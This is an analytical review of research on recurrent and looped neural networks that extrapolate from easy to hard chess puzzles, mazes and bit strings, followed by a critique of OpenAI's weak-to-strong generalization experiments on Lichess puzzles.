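Recall doesn't stop the network from learning a routine that works only for a particular number of iterations, such as one that produces its answer on the thirtieth. Bansal and colleagues discourage this with a progressive loss. For each batch of training examples, the program picks a random n from 0 to m − 1 and a random k from 1 to m − n. It runs n iterations without using them to compute weight updates, then runs k more and scores the answer. With m = 30, for instance, it might run 12 iterations and then train the network to reach the solution within the next seven. A separate run uses all m iterations, and the program minimizes

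L = (1 − α) · L_max_iters + α · L_progressive

The first term is the error after the full run, the second is the error after the random run, and α sets the balance between them. Since the block has no information about which iteration it is on, it has to make progress from whatever partial solution it receives.

The two additions helped networks solve much larger problems than those they were trained on. In one task, the network reads a string of bits and reports, at each point, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After training on 32-bit strings, networks with recall and progressive loss solved over 97% of 512-bit strings within about 200 iterations, while the basic design solved none. In mazes, networks trained on 9 by 9 examples solved 97% of 59 by 59 mazes on average with both additions and 83% with recall alone. The best network solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201 by 201, and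 20 of its 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

There is reason to expect weaker results than these in chess. Each convolutional layer passes information only one square in each direction, so a large maze needs many iterations just to carry information from one end to the other. On a chessboard, two iterations of a four-layer block are enough to carry information between any two squares, and the board is no larger for a longer mate. Extra iterations therefore help in chess only if the network has learned to use them for something besides moving information, which the design doesn't guarantee.

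### Overthinking and fixed points

Without recall, accuracy often collapses when a network runs for far more iterations than in training, a failure called overthinking. Bansal and colleagues measured how much the features changed from one iteration to the next. In mazes, the changes shrank towards zero for networks with recall and progressive loss, and exploded for networks without recall. The networks with recall appeared to approach a fixed point, a set of features that the block leaves unchanged.

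In another experiment, they ran a network on one maze for 50 iterations, then replaced its features with those from a different maze. The network with recall recovered and solved the maze in its input, while one without recall would continue with the maze described by the replacement features.

A network that followed the recursion for forced wins would settle on a label for each position. Once a position enters one of the winning sets W_n, it stays in all the later ones, so its label changes at most once, and the change comes later for deeper wins. Experimenters can look for this delay, since a network using a compact rule or stored patterns has no obvious reason to settle later on deeper positions. Settling alone is weak evidence that a network follows the recursion, because a network can also settle on a wrong answer.

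Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, works out what convergence requires. The first condition is local attraction, meaning a small disturbance near the fixed point dies away. This depends on the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the features affects them one iteration later. If its spectral radius (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1, the fixed point attracts nearby states. If the spectral radius is above 1, at least one kind of disturbance grows.

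The second condition is that the fixed point depends on the input. A single number can illustrate why recall matters here. If the update is

x_(t+1) = 0.5 x_t + 1

then x approaches 2 from any starting value, so the original problem has no effect on the final answer. With recall, the update could instead be

x_(t+1) = 0.5 x_t + x_0

and x approaches 2x_0, which differs for every input x_0. Labovich proves a more general version under mild assumptions. Without recall, almost every choice of weights gives a network only isolated fixed points, and the input can at most select one of them. With recall, the fixed point can vary smoothly with the input.

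Labovich's third condition, geometry, is that the weights satisfying the first two conditions should form a broad region, so that training has a good chance of finding it. Outer normalization, which rescales the features after each update, helps by shrinking the spectral radius. In one sudoku network the radius was 0.96, and removing the normalization at the same states raised it to 5.59.

Labovich calls the three conditions necessary but not sufficient. For example, one sudoku network converged on four of the five inputs checked, with an average spectral radius of 0.97, but networks with its configuration solved only 0.6% of the hard puzzles on average. The conditions also apply only close to a fixed point, so they don't guarantee that the network will reach it from its starting state. On chess puzzles, the looped networks did only about as well as a fixed 15-layer network, and Labovich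 describes chess as the least naturally iterative of the three tasks tested.

### Does the starting state matter?

A network doesn't always need to reach a fixed point to answer correctly. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) tested a broader property, path independence. Given enough iterations, a path-independent network has the same long-run behaviour on an input whatever state it starts from. That behaviour can be a fixed point or a repeating cycle of states. One maze network never settled on a single state but still got nearly 100% of its answers right.

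To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues run a network on two problems, then run it again on each problem starting from the other's final features. They compare the new final features with the original ones for the same problem, and a score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. On 13 by 13 mazes, a network that scored 1.00 solved every maze, while one that scored 0.32 had an accuracy of 87%. Across many networks and several tasks, networks with higher scores tended to perform better on harder problems.

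The correlation could have another cause, so they also changed the training. Starting half of the examples from random features or randomly varying the number of iterations raised both path independence and accuracy on the bit-string task. Penalizing path independence lowered both. This is fairly good evidence of a causal link, although changes to training can have other effects.

Chess positions can repeat, which can stop a search from correcting wrong labels. For example, a drawn position A might have only one move, leading to B, where the opponent's only move leads back to A. If a search starts with A wrongly labelled as won and B as lost, neither label ever changes because each follows from the other. Retrograde analysis avoids this by starting with only the checkmates labelled, so its result depends on its starting state. The counter game has no such loops, so backward search there corrects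 any wrong starting labels after enough rounds. Path independence is therefore a less natural goal for chess than for mazes, though the difference may not matter much for short mates.

### A limited window for extra iterations

Even when training goes perfectly, extra iterations can help up to a point and then make results worse. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (October 2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues derived limits for a simplified transformer that decides which points in a graph are connected. Each loop triples the distance information has travelled, so t loops cover 3^t steps, and with too few loops the model misses real connections. Training also leaves a slight bias towards treating all points as connected. This bias grows with each loop, so with too many loops the model reports false connections.

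The network is certain to get every connection right when the number of test loops T satisfies two inequalities:

T > log_3( ln(s(1 + τ)/(1 − τ)) / (−ln ρ) )

T < log_3( 1 + (3^K − 1)/ln(1 + δ/κ) · ln(1 + τN/((1 − τ)s)) )

In the lower limit, s is the size of the largest connected group and τ is the threshold for declaring two points connected. ρ is close to 1 when information spreads slowly through the graph. The upper limit also depends on N, the total number of points, and K, the number of loops in training. δ is the error left after those loops, and κ is the average number of separate groups in a training graph, minus one.

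In one of their examples, the network trains with three loops on eight separate chains of four points and is tested on two chains of 16 points. With τ = 1/2, the lower limit is about 5.5 and the upper about 10.7, so any number of loops from six to ten is safe. Training with four loops instead raises the upper limit to about 27. This gain assumes that training reaches the best possible weights, which Yang and colleagues found gets harder as the number of training loops increases.

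The network in this analysis has no recall. If any error remains after training, the network's features eventually approach the same uniform pattern for every graph, the loss of input dependence that Labovich describes. Recall might remove the upper limit, but the proof doesn't cover that case. It also doesn't cover forced wins, where one overlooked reply can overturn the result, so we can't use the figures to decide how many iterations a chess network should run.

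Networks trained the same way can also differ in how well they extrapolate. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 60. Some runs stayed accurate on numbers much longer than those in training, while others did just as well on short numbers but failed soon after 20 digits. Randomly varying the number of loops during training made the runs more alike, but it could also make them consistently learn a method that didn't extrapolate. A depth experiment on forced wins therefore needs several independently trained networks, because a single success or failure could be due to chance.

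## Recurrent networks trained on easy chess puzzles

Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), Bansal and colleagues (2022) and Labovich (2026) each trained recurrent networks and networks with a fixed number of layers on lower-rated Lichess puzzles, then tested them on higher-rated ones. The recurrent networks did clearly better in the first two experiments, but the two kinds performed almost equally well in the third. In other tasks, such as mazes, recurrent networks solved problems many times larger than any in training. They made no comparable jump in chess, and most of their lead over the fixed-depth networks was already present on easy puzzles.

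### Three versions of one experiment

In all three experiments, the network receives the position as twelve 8 by 8 grids, one for each type of piece in each colour. Each grid has ones where such a piece stands and zeros elsewhere. The correct answer is another 8 by 8 grid, with ones on the squares the moving piece leaves and lands on. Schwarzschild and colleagues take the two squares with the highest confidence and count a puzzle as solved only if both match the first move of the solution.

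This format omits some details, such as which piece a promoted pawn becomes. Schwarzschild's doctoral thesis, *Deep Thinking Systems* (2023), notes that the grids also leave out whether a player may still castle. These details presumably matter in few puzzles.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles | 600,000 rated below 1,385 | The same 600,000, less 20% for validation | 40,000 rated below 1,600 |
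| Main test on harder puzzles | 100,000 rated above 1,385 | The next 100,000 in order of rating | 10,000 rated 1,600 to 2,000 |
| Repeated block | Four convolutional layers | Four convolutional layers | One transformer layer |
| Iterations in training | 20 | Up to 30 | Up to 30 |
| Fixed network | 84 to 100 layers | 124 layers | 15 layers |

In the first two experiments, the feed-forward network has the same layout as the recurrent one, except that each copy of the block has its own weights. With one layer before the block and three after it, 20 iterations of a four-layer block make 84 layers, and 30 make 124. Bansal and colleagues added recall, which feeds the original board into the block at every iteration, and progressive loss, which trains the network to improve on its own partial results.

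Labovich's best looped network uses both additions, but its block is a single transformer layer, and it was trained on a twelfth as many puzzles as Bansal and colleagues' networks. It runs for 500 iterations at test time. Labovich trained every configuration ten times from different random starting points and reports the averages.

| Network | Unseen easy puzzles | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, recurrent | 92% | 74% to 75% |
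| 2021, feed-forward | 84% | Roughly 61% to 69% |
| 2022, recurrent with recall and progressive loss | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| 2022, recurrent with neither | 92.9% | 78.8% |
| 2022, feed-forward | 83.2% | 61.2% |
| 2026, best looped | 78.3% | 41.3% |
| 2026, best fixed | 78.0% | 40.5% |

The 2021 figures for harder puzzles are approximate because they were read off a graph in Schwarzschild's thesis. The original paper gives no exact numbers for these puzzles and describes the gains from extra iterations in chess as modest.

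### How much harder the harder puzzles are

The 82.7% and the 41.3% come from very different tests. Bansal and colleagues' main test puzzles are only slightly harder than the hardest training puzzles. They don't give the highest rating among these test puzzles, but we can estimate it from Miłosz and Kapusta's later collection of Lichess puzzles, which has a mean rating of 1,516 and a standard deviation of 543. If the ratings in 2021 followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread, about 40% of puzzles were below 1,385. The full database then held about 1.5 million puzzles, and the next 100,000 would end at a rating of about 1,480. Since a typical rating is uncertain by about 85 points, some of these puzzles probably belong below the 1,385 cutoff.

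Schwarzschild's thesis also contains graphs for puzzles further up the list. The table combines them with the same rough estimate of ratings:

| Place in order of rating | Estimated ratings | Accuracy range on the graph's axis |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 to 700,000 | 1,385 to 1,480 | 74.1% to 74.9% |
| 800,000 to 850,000 | 1,570 to 1,620 | 60.8% to 61.6% |
| 850,000 to 900,000 | 1,620 to 1,660 | 57.0% to 57.8% |
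| 900,000 to 950,000 | 1,660 to 1,710 | 52.6% to 53.6% |
| 1,000,000 to 1,050,000 | 1,760 to 1,810 | 45.8% to 46.6% |

(The caption gives the last group as puzzles 100,000 to 150,000. Those would be training puzzles, so this is presumably a misprint. The first row assumes that the main 2021 test used the next 100,000 puzzles, as the 2022 test did.)

These networks trained on 15 times as many puzzles as Labovich's networks and solved about 46% of puzzles rated around 1,785. Labovich's 41.3% on puzzles rated 1,600 to 2,000 is therefore a better result than it seems when compared with 82.7%.

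Bansal and colleagues also tested their improved networks on two harder groups of puzzles, one starting at puzzle 1,000,000. Recall and progressive loss still helped, but they saw "an apparent ceiling" on generalization from easy puzzles to much harder ones, and left the explanation to future work.

This ceiling may not be a failure to extrapolate. Ratings measure how hard puzzles are for people, so people also solve fewer of the high-rated ones. By the Elo formula, a person who solves 74.5% of puzzles rated 1,430 should solve only about 27% of those rated 1,785. The 2021 networks solved 46%, so on these estimates their accuracy fell less steeply than a person's would. This isn't evidence of extrapolation either, because some of what makes a puzzle hard for people, such as a quiet first move, may be less difficult for a network.

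None of the three papers reports how many chess puzzles a network of the same design solves when trained on puzzles of all ratings. If it also solved about half of the puzzles rated near 1,785, training only on easy puzzles would have lowered accuracy on those puzzles very little. For mazes and strings of bits, Schwarzschild and colleagues did train networks directly on harder problems, and they report that these networks and the ones trained on easier problems both solved nearly all the larger mazes and longer strings.

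### What extra iterations add in chess

In the 2021 experiment, increasing the number of iterations from 20 to 24 raised accuracy on the main test by less than a percentage point, judging by the graph. On the harder groups of puzzles, running up to 28 iterations changed accuracy by at most a point, since the graphs' accuracy axes span no more than that. Accuracy falls by about 15 points from the first of these groups to the last, so the extra computation recovered very little of the loss.

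Even this small gain may not come from further calculation. Schwarzschild and colleagues take the network's answer from whichever iteration has the highest confidence, so a longer run gives them more answers to choose from. Choosing the most confident of 24 answers could beat choosing from 20 even if the later answers were no better on average.

Bansal and colleagues give the peak accuracy of each recurrent design on the next 100,000 puzzles, and the iteration at which it occurs:

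| Design | Peak accuracy | Iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 78.8% | 32 |
| Recall only | 82.1% | 29 |
| Progressive loss only | 82.3% | 43 |
| Both | 82.7% | 57 |

Either addition alone brings most of the improvement. The differences among the last three rows are no larger than the recall-only result's standard error of 0.7 points. The recall-only networks peak at iteration 29, within the range used in training, so they get almost the full benefit without extra iterations.

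Having both additions matters more for long runs. After about 70 iterations, accuracy fell seriously in the networks that lacked one or both, a problem called overthinking. The networks with both kept their accuracy, but there is little sign that running them longer improved it in chess.

Labovich's results give chess accuracy only after 500 iterations, so they don't help with this question. They show that a good looped network can still answer well after running that long, but it might have reached the same answers by iteration 30.

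### The contrast with mazes and strings of bits

Bansal and colleagues used the same general design for all three of their tasks, so we can compare chess directly with the others. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, had already released the data for all three as one software package. Prefix sums are the odd-or-even task on strings of bits described above. The figures below are for recurrent networks with recall and progressive loss:

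| Test | Recurrent | Feed-forward | Recurrent iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen 32-bit strings | 100% | 99.8% | 30 |
| 48-bit strings | 99.96% | 27.2% | 26 |
| 512-bit strings | 97.1% | 0% | 237 |
| Unseen 9 by 9 mazes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 30 |
| 13 by 13 mazes | 99.9% | 38.2% | 70 |
| 59 by 59 mazes | 97.3% | 0% | 984 |
| Unseen easy puzzles | 94.2% | 83.2% | 30 |
| Next 100,000 puzzles | 82.7% | 61.2% | 57 |

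In the first two tasks, both kinds of network are nearly perfect on new problems of the training size, and the feed-forward networks fail only on larger ones. This is much better evidence of extrapolation than the chess result, because performance on the easy problems doesn't predict the difference on the harder ones.

The two zeros in the table are less informative than they look. Information moves only one position per layer, so in a network with 124 layers the first bit of a 512-bit string can't affect the last, however long the network is trained. The 48-bit strings and 13 by 13 mazes are fairer tests, and the recurrent networks easily outperform the feed-forward ones on those too. Adding layers didn't help much. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained feed-forward networks with up to 528 layers on 32-bit strings, and the best result at any depth was 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit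 strings.

A simple rule solves these mazes. They have no loops and exactly one route between the two ends, so any open square with only one open neighbour is a dead end, unless it is the start or the finish. Filling in a dead end may turn its neighbour into another, and repeating this eventually leaves only the route. A network that learned this step on small mazes could solve much larger ones by repeating it. Bansal and colleagues don't show that their networks learned this rule, but its existence makes the result less surprising. Chess has no known local step like this. The recursion for forced wins also repeats, but it requires the network to keep track of many positions that aren't on the board.

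The labels also differ in how much of the solution they contain. The target for a 32-bit string gives the correct answer at every position, so each example includes the solutions to 31 shorter problems. A maze label marks the entire route. A chess label marks only the first move, so the network gets no direct information about the opponent's replies or the moves that refute them.

A more basic difference is that the chess networks never mastered the easy problems. The maze networks solved about 99.7% of both the training mazes and unseen 9 by 9 mazes. The chess networks solved 99.3% of their training puzzles but only 94.2% of unseen puzzles from the same range, so part of what they learned was specific to the training puzzles. If a network's basic step is sometimes wrong, repeating it can repeat or compound the mistakes.

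Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at the output after each iteration, and chess again differed from the other tasks. In a representative string, the bits settle in order from first to last, much as they would in a simple program. In one maze, the output marks two possible routes at the fourth iteration and only the correct one at the seventh. In a chess example, the output shows equal uncertainty for every square after the first iteration, and it still looks that way at the fourteenth. At the fifteenth, it gives weight to several moves of a black rook and to a queen check, and over the next five it settles on the correct rook move.

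I'd be wary of interpreting this as the network comparing candidate moves the way a player might. The output layers were trained only on the block's features from the final training iteration, so a blank board early on doesn't mean the network was idle. A shift from one move to another also doesn't mean that it examined the replies to either.

Sudoku is a closer comparison to chess because the grid stays the same size as the puzzles get harder. Labovich measured difficulty by how often a solving program had to undo a guess. The training puzzles needed fewer than 38 reversals, and the harder test puzzles needed more. The best looped network solved 57.8% of unseen easy puzzles and 34.7% of hard ones. No fixed network averaged more than 4% on easy puzzles or 0.2% on hard ones, despite having about twelve times as many parameters. Looping clearly helps with sudoku, but the fixed networks solved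 so few easy puzzles that their failure on hard ones is weak evidence about extrapolation.

On prefix sums, Labovich's best looped network solved 99.9% of 512-bit strings after training on 32-bit strings. Labovich excluded the fixed networks from this comparison because their 15 layers of narrow attention couldn't span 512 bits. Even on 32-bit strings, the best fixed configuration averaged 60.3%, while several looped ones averaged 100%.

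### The lead already existed on easy puzzles

In 2022, the recurrent networks led the feed-forward ones by 11 percentage points on easy puzzles and by 21.5 points on harder ones. Percentage points are a poor measure of whether recurrence helps more on harder puzzles, because a network that already solves 94% of the easy ones has little room to extend its lead.

The Elo formula provides a better scale. A solver with accuracy p performs like a player rated

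400 · log_10( p / (1 − p) )

points above the puzzles. On the harder puzzles, 82.7% corresponds to an advantage of 272 points over the puzzles and 61.2% to an advantage of 79, so the recurrent networks were 193 points stronger. The same calculation for easy puzzles gives a lead of 205 points. Two chess players whose strengths differed by about 200 points would produce much the same pattern, with no need for one of them to have a special ability to extrapolate.

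The table applies this calculation to three comparisons:

| Comparison | Lead on easy puzzles | Lead on harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, recurrent with both additions over feed-forward | 205 | 193 |
| 2022, recurrent with both additions over neither | 36 | 43 |
| 2026, best looped over best fixed | 3 | 6 |

The conversion is rough because each test mixes puzzles of many ratings, and I wouldn't read anything into a difference of ten points. The 2021 results are too approximate for the table, but they show the same pattern. The recurrent networks led by about 136 points on easy puzzles and, judging by the graph, by between 50 and 110 on harder ones. In both early experiments, the recurrent networks already had almost all of their lead on the easy puzzles.

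The results on mazes are very different. The feed-forward networks did slightly better than the recurrent networks on unseen 9 by 9 mazes, but they solved only 38% of 13 by 13 mazes, while the recurrent networks solved nearly all of them. A constant difference in general strength could not produce this reversal.

Labovich's results allow a more direct check, because they cover many configurations of both kinds with a wide range of scores. We can pick a looped and a fixed network that did equally well on easy puzzles and see which did better on harder ones:

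| Easy, looped | Easy, fixed | Harder, looped | Harder, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.3% | 78.0% | 41.3% | 40.5% |
| 75.0% | 75.0% | 38.4% | 37.5% |
| 72.5% | 72.4% | 36.3% | 35.5% |
| 70.3% | 70.4% | 34.9% | 34.0% |

The looped networks lead by slightly less than a point each time. Other close matches in the data give leads of about 0.5 to 1.5 points. This is the best evidence in the three papers that looping helps specifically with harder chess puzzles. But all the configurations share one set of test puzzles, so the four rows aren't independent, and a lead of about one point is tiny compared with a drop of 37.

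Removing recall from Labovich's networks has a much larger effect, but it makes them much worse at easy puzzles as well as harder ones. The best looped network without recall solved 43.9% of easy puzzles and 17.2% of harder ones.

### Why the advantage disappeared in 2026

The most likely reason is that the 2022 feed-forward networks were unusually weak. Each convolutional layer connects 512 channels to 512 others through 3 by 3 filters, which takes about 2.4 million weights. A block of four layers has about 9.4 million, and the feed-forward network has 30 separate blocks, or about 283 million weights. Training had to fit all of these weights using 480,000 puzzles. Schwarzschild and colleagues state that their 2021 networks had no batch normalization, a common method for keeping very deep networks trainable, and Bansal and colleagues describe a very similar design.

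The feed-forward chess networks in 2022 solved 96.9% of their training puzzles on average, and 83.2% of unseen easy ones. The recurrent networks solved over 99% and about 94%, respectively. A feed-forward network can represent anything that a recurrent network of the same depth can, because its blocks can all have the same weights. Its lower score on easy puzzles must therefore come from the training, not from a limit on what it can compute.

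Bansal and colleagues' method of choosing networks may have made the gap look larger. Their rule was to exclude any network with less than 99% training accuracy, and they report that about half of the chess networks failed to converge. But the average training accuracy for the feed-forward chess networks is below 99%, so at least some of the networks included in that average missed the threshold. If the rule removed poorly trained recurrent networks but not poorly trained feed-forward ones, the comparison was uneven. They don't give results with all networks included, so we can't tell how much difference this made.

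Excluding failed runs is reasonable when measuring what a well-trained network can do, but it hides how unreliable the training is. In one of Labovich's looped configurations, networks trained at the lowest learning rate averaged 69.6% on easy puzzles, while all ten runs at a rate ten times higher scored zero.

Labovich's fixed networks are a stronger baseline. They have 15 layers, each with normalization, and 12 to 18 million parameters. Their transformer layers can also connect any two squares directly, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers to relate a bishop on one side of the board to a king on the other. These fixed networks matched the looped ones on easy puzzles, and with that gap closed, the gap on harder puzzles almost disappeared too.

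The smaller training set seems a less likely explanation. With only 40,000 examples, a network with few weights should have an advantage because it can memorize fewer of them. The looped network has about 1.4 million parameters, so the small dataset should, if anything, have increased its lead. But both kinds of network may have seen so few puzzles that they were limited by how many common patterns they knew, which could have hidden a difference in their ability to calculate. Settling this would require training the same pair of networks on both amounts of data.

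Even the small lead that looped networks still had in 2026 may be partly luck. Labovich tried 24 looped configurations with recall on chess and 12 fixed ones, so the looped networks had twice as many chances to produce a high best result. On harder puzzles, the best looped configuration beat the best fixed one by 0.8 points, which is less than its own standard deviation of 1.2 points across ten runs.

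Looping had one clear advantage in this experiment, as the best looped network did as well as fixed networks with at least eight times as many parameters. This is useful for anyone who wants a small chess network, but it isn't evidence that looping improves extrapolation.

### Whether more iterations mean more look-ahead

If a recurrent chess network looked one ply further ahead with each iteration, it could find a mate in ten after 20 iterations and a mate in 15 after 30. Hardly any Lichess puzzles are that long, and more than nine in ten have solutions of at most three moves. The range of iterations used in training would therefore be enough for almost every puzzle in the test, and the network would not need iteration 57.

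A 512-bit string is different because thirty iterations can carry information across only about 150 positions, so the network has to run more iterations than it used in training to solve the problem. Splitting chess puzzles by rating never forces a network to do this. Small gains from extra iterations on chess puzzles are therefore weak evidence either for or against look-ahead. Extra iterations could still matter if the network needs several for each ply, but none of the three papers measures how many it needs.

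The rating split adds to the problem because it puts short and long solutions on both sides of the cutoff. When the network solves another puzzle with an extra iteration, the solution may be no longer than those in the training set. Since only the first move counts, the network may also have found that move without working out what follows.

A small gain could have a simpler explanation. Extra iterations might help the network choose between two moves it already rates almost equally, or correct an error from earlier iterations. Either would raise accuracy on puzzles of any length. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that extra iterations slightly lowered accuracy on strings and mazes of the training size, which makes the gains on larger problems more convincing. The same comparison is necessary in chess, because depth would be an unlikely explanation if extra iterations helped equally on easy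 and harder puzzles.

*Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (the 2025 wargames paper) builds on the recall architecture to play other games. It describes the earlier networks as extrapolating to larger problems and improving with more iterations, which is fair for mazes and strings but overstates the chess results. Of the later studies, Labovich's experiment comes closest to repeating the chess test, although it changes the network, the amount of data and the rating cutoff all at once.

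None of the three chess papers reports results by mate length, although Lichess tags most of the puzzles needed to do so. An experimenter could take mates in one to five with similar ratings and record the accuracy for each length after every iteration. If the network uses extra iterations to look further ahead, it should need more of them to find the correct first move in longer mates, and running extra iterations should improve accuracy mostly on those mates.

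The same test would be stronger with new training. A network could learn from mates in one and two with a limit of perhaps four or five iterations, so that longer mates might require more computation than it used in training. Bansal and colleagues' chess networks took one to two days to train on four graphics cards, and their code is public, so the work required is modest. The results should include failed runs, since about half of the 2022 chess networks didn't converge.

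## Chess puzzles in weak-to-strong experiments

The recurrent networks in the last section started from random weights and learned from correct answers. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used the same collection of Lichess puzzles to test whether large language models trained on the answers of smaller, weaker ones would outperform them. In their main chess experiment, the training and test puzzles have the same mix of difficulties, so we can learn little about depth from it. In a smaller experiment in an appendix, which splits the puzzles by rating and uses correct labels, training on easy puzzles did not improve performance on the hardest.

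### Learning from a weaker model

Weak-to-strong generalization means that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels performs better than the weaker model. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than they are. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then use it to answer a fresh set of problems. Its answers, right and wrong, are the weak labels.
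2. Train a large model on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

Both models have already been through pretraining, and the extra training is called fine-tuning. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling that weak supervision closes:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

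In an image-classification test, for example, the weak model scored 56.6%, the strong model scored 64.2% after training on the weak model's labels, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%. A PGR of zero means the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100% means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

The formula leaves out the large model's performance before fine-tuning, which is important in chess. Suppose the small model solves 20% of puzzles and the large model solves 45% before fine-tuning. The large model solves 40% after training on weak labels, and would solve 60% after training on correct ones. The PGR is 50%, even though the weak labels made the large model worse.

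### The 2023 chess experiment

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They fine-tuned each weak model on 50,000 random puzzles with correct labels, had it label another 50,000 to train the student models, and tested on 5,000 more. Only the first move of the solution counted. The weak labels came from greedy decoding, which takes the model's single most likely answer, so they didn't show how confident the weak model was.

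The models received each puzzle as a list of all the moves in the game so far, in the same notation as the chess games in the pretraining data, and not as a picture or a list of the pieces. One example runs to White's 22nd move, and the correct answer is for Black's queen to take a rook on c1 with check. The puzzle is a mate in two, since Black can mate on the next move however White replies, yet its rating is only 695.

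With this format, a model has to work out where the pieces stand before it can solve the puzzle. The input's length depends on how late in the game the puzzle occurs, not on the length of the win. The model may therefore answer wrongly because it lost track of a piece rather than because it failed to look far enough ahead.

Burns and colleagues plot the chess accuracies and describe the PGR in the text. With the smallest supervisors, the PGR was close to zero, and students of different sizes reached about the same accuracy. With larger supervisors and a small gap between supervisor and student, the PGR could exceed 40%. For any one supervisor, it fell as the student got larger. In the 22 language tasks, by contrast, the PGR rose with student size and was often above 50% for the largest students.

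PGR can fall even when larger students play no worse. If the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and the student 30%, raising the ceiling from 45% to 70% lowers the PGR from 40% to 20%. PGR also doesn't account for how well a model plays before fine-tuning, which improves with size. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model before fine-tuning, so the weak labels harmed them even if their PGR was positive.

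### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Because small gaps worked better than large ones, Burns and colleagues tried dividing a large gap into steps, a method called bootstrapping. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels new puzzles for the next. The researchers used two intermediate models before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

Bootstrapping raised the PGR in chess, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with the student's size, whereas with direct training it levelled off as the gap widened. Bootstrapping produced small gains in preliminary tests on the language tasks and none in the third setting, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

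The improvement in chess could come from the intermediate models rather than the smallest one. Each intermediate model gained more chess ability in pretraining than the one before it, so it can correct some of the labels it was trained on and pass on better ones. A useful control would be to have the last intermediate model label puzzles without training on weak labels first. If the final student did equally well, the earlier steps of the chain would have contributed nothing.

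### Shared mistakes

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test puzzles on which student and supervisor choose the same move. Agreement was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, in which case the two must share some mistakes. For example, if the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles and the student agrees with it on 45%, they choose the same wrong move on at least 15%.

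If the student makes the same wrong move as its supervisor, that is better evidence of copying than a shared error in a yes-or-no task, where two wrong answers are always identical. It isn't conclusive, because both models learned from the same kind of games and may favor the same bad check. Comparing the supervisor's moves with the student's before fine-tuning would show how much they already agreed.

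Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, in chess and in the other tasks. This is surprising because larger models have more capacity to copy a supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data.

### Weak labels are not shallow labels

The puzzles for the weak model, the student and the test are all random samples of the same collection, so the student has trained on wins as long as nearly all of those in the test. It can outperform its supervisor without solving any puzzle longer than those it trained on. If that collection had the same mix as the Lichess database in 2026, the student's 50,000 training puzzles included about 270 mates in four or more, and the 5,000 test puzzles included about 27, too few for a reliable score on long mates.

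The experiment measures how well a strong model learns from unreliable labels. The weak model's labels are presumably more accurate on short puzzles, which are easier. But the strong model also trains on the harder puzzles, often with wrong answers, whereas a depth split would leave those puzzles out of training.

How much a student improves on its supervisor also depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. In synthetic tests on a science-question dataset, Burns and colleagues trained students on labels with random errors, and the students were much more accurate than the labels. When the students could easily predict the supervisor's errors, they improved on it very little. A weak chess model that always chooses an immediate check over a quiet winning move makes a predictable error, and more training puzzles would only reinforce it.

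### Training only on easy puzzles

The appendix on easy-to-hard generalization covers chess and the language tasks, and it uses only correct training labels. For chess, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1,300 in steps of 100. They used 50,000 puzzles for each cutoff except 800, where they had only 25,000. They tested the models on puzzles of all ratings and, separately, on those rated 2,000 or higher.

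On the full test set, the fine-tuned models beat the same models without fine-tuning, even when the training puzzles were all rated below 800. On the hard puzzles, they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. For models trained with cutoffs of 900 and 1,200, the improvement usually extended beyond the training range, often to ratings of 1,500 or more, but they did worse than before fine-tuning on the hardest puzzles.

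An improvement on puzzles rated 1,500 after training on puzzles rated below 900 is easy-to-hard generalization, but it may not involve any new ability to look ahead. The pretraining games record the moves people played, which are often not the best ones, whereas solving a puzzle requires the best move. Fine-tuning on easy puzzles might teach the model to give the best move it can find instead of predicting a typical human one. That would help with every puzzle within the model's existing ability but no others, which is roughly what happened.

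The small loss on the hardest puzzles also fits this account, if the easy puzzles taught the models to expect an obvious solution. Burns and colleagues describe the models as shifting towards easy puzzles at the expense of hard ones. They also caution that a puzzle's rating reflects the difficulty of the whole solution, while the models give only the first move.

The appendix also ranks language questions by the smallest model that reliably answers them correctly. With this ranking, accuracy generally improved as the training set included harder questions, even though every label was correct and the number of examples stayed the same. Another ranking uses GPT-4's judgements of which of two questions is easier. Preliminary results with this ranking were better, but Burns and colleagues note that errors in GPT-4's judgements could have made generalization look better than it was.

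### Chess in the pretraining data

Burns and colleagues worry about pretraining leakage, which is unusually direct in chess because the pretraining data included games by players rated 1,800 or higher, recorded in the same notation as the puzzles.

The overlap could extend to individual games. Lichess puzzles come from real games, and the input in this experiment is the game up to the puzzle position. If that game was in the pretraining data, the model had already been trained on the move that came next. Burns and colleagues don't mention checking for this in their account of the data. The rating limit excludes many games, and players often miss the winning move, so the effect may be small.

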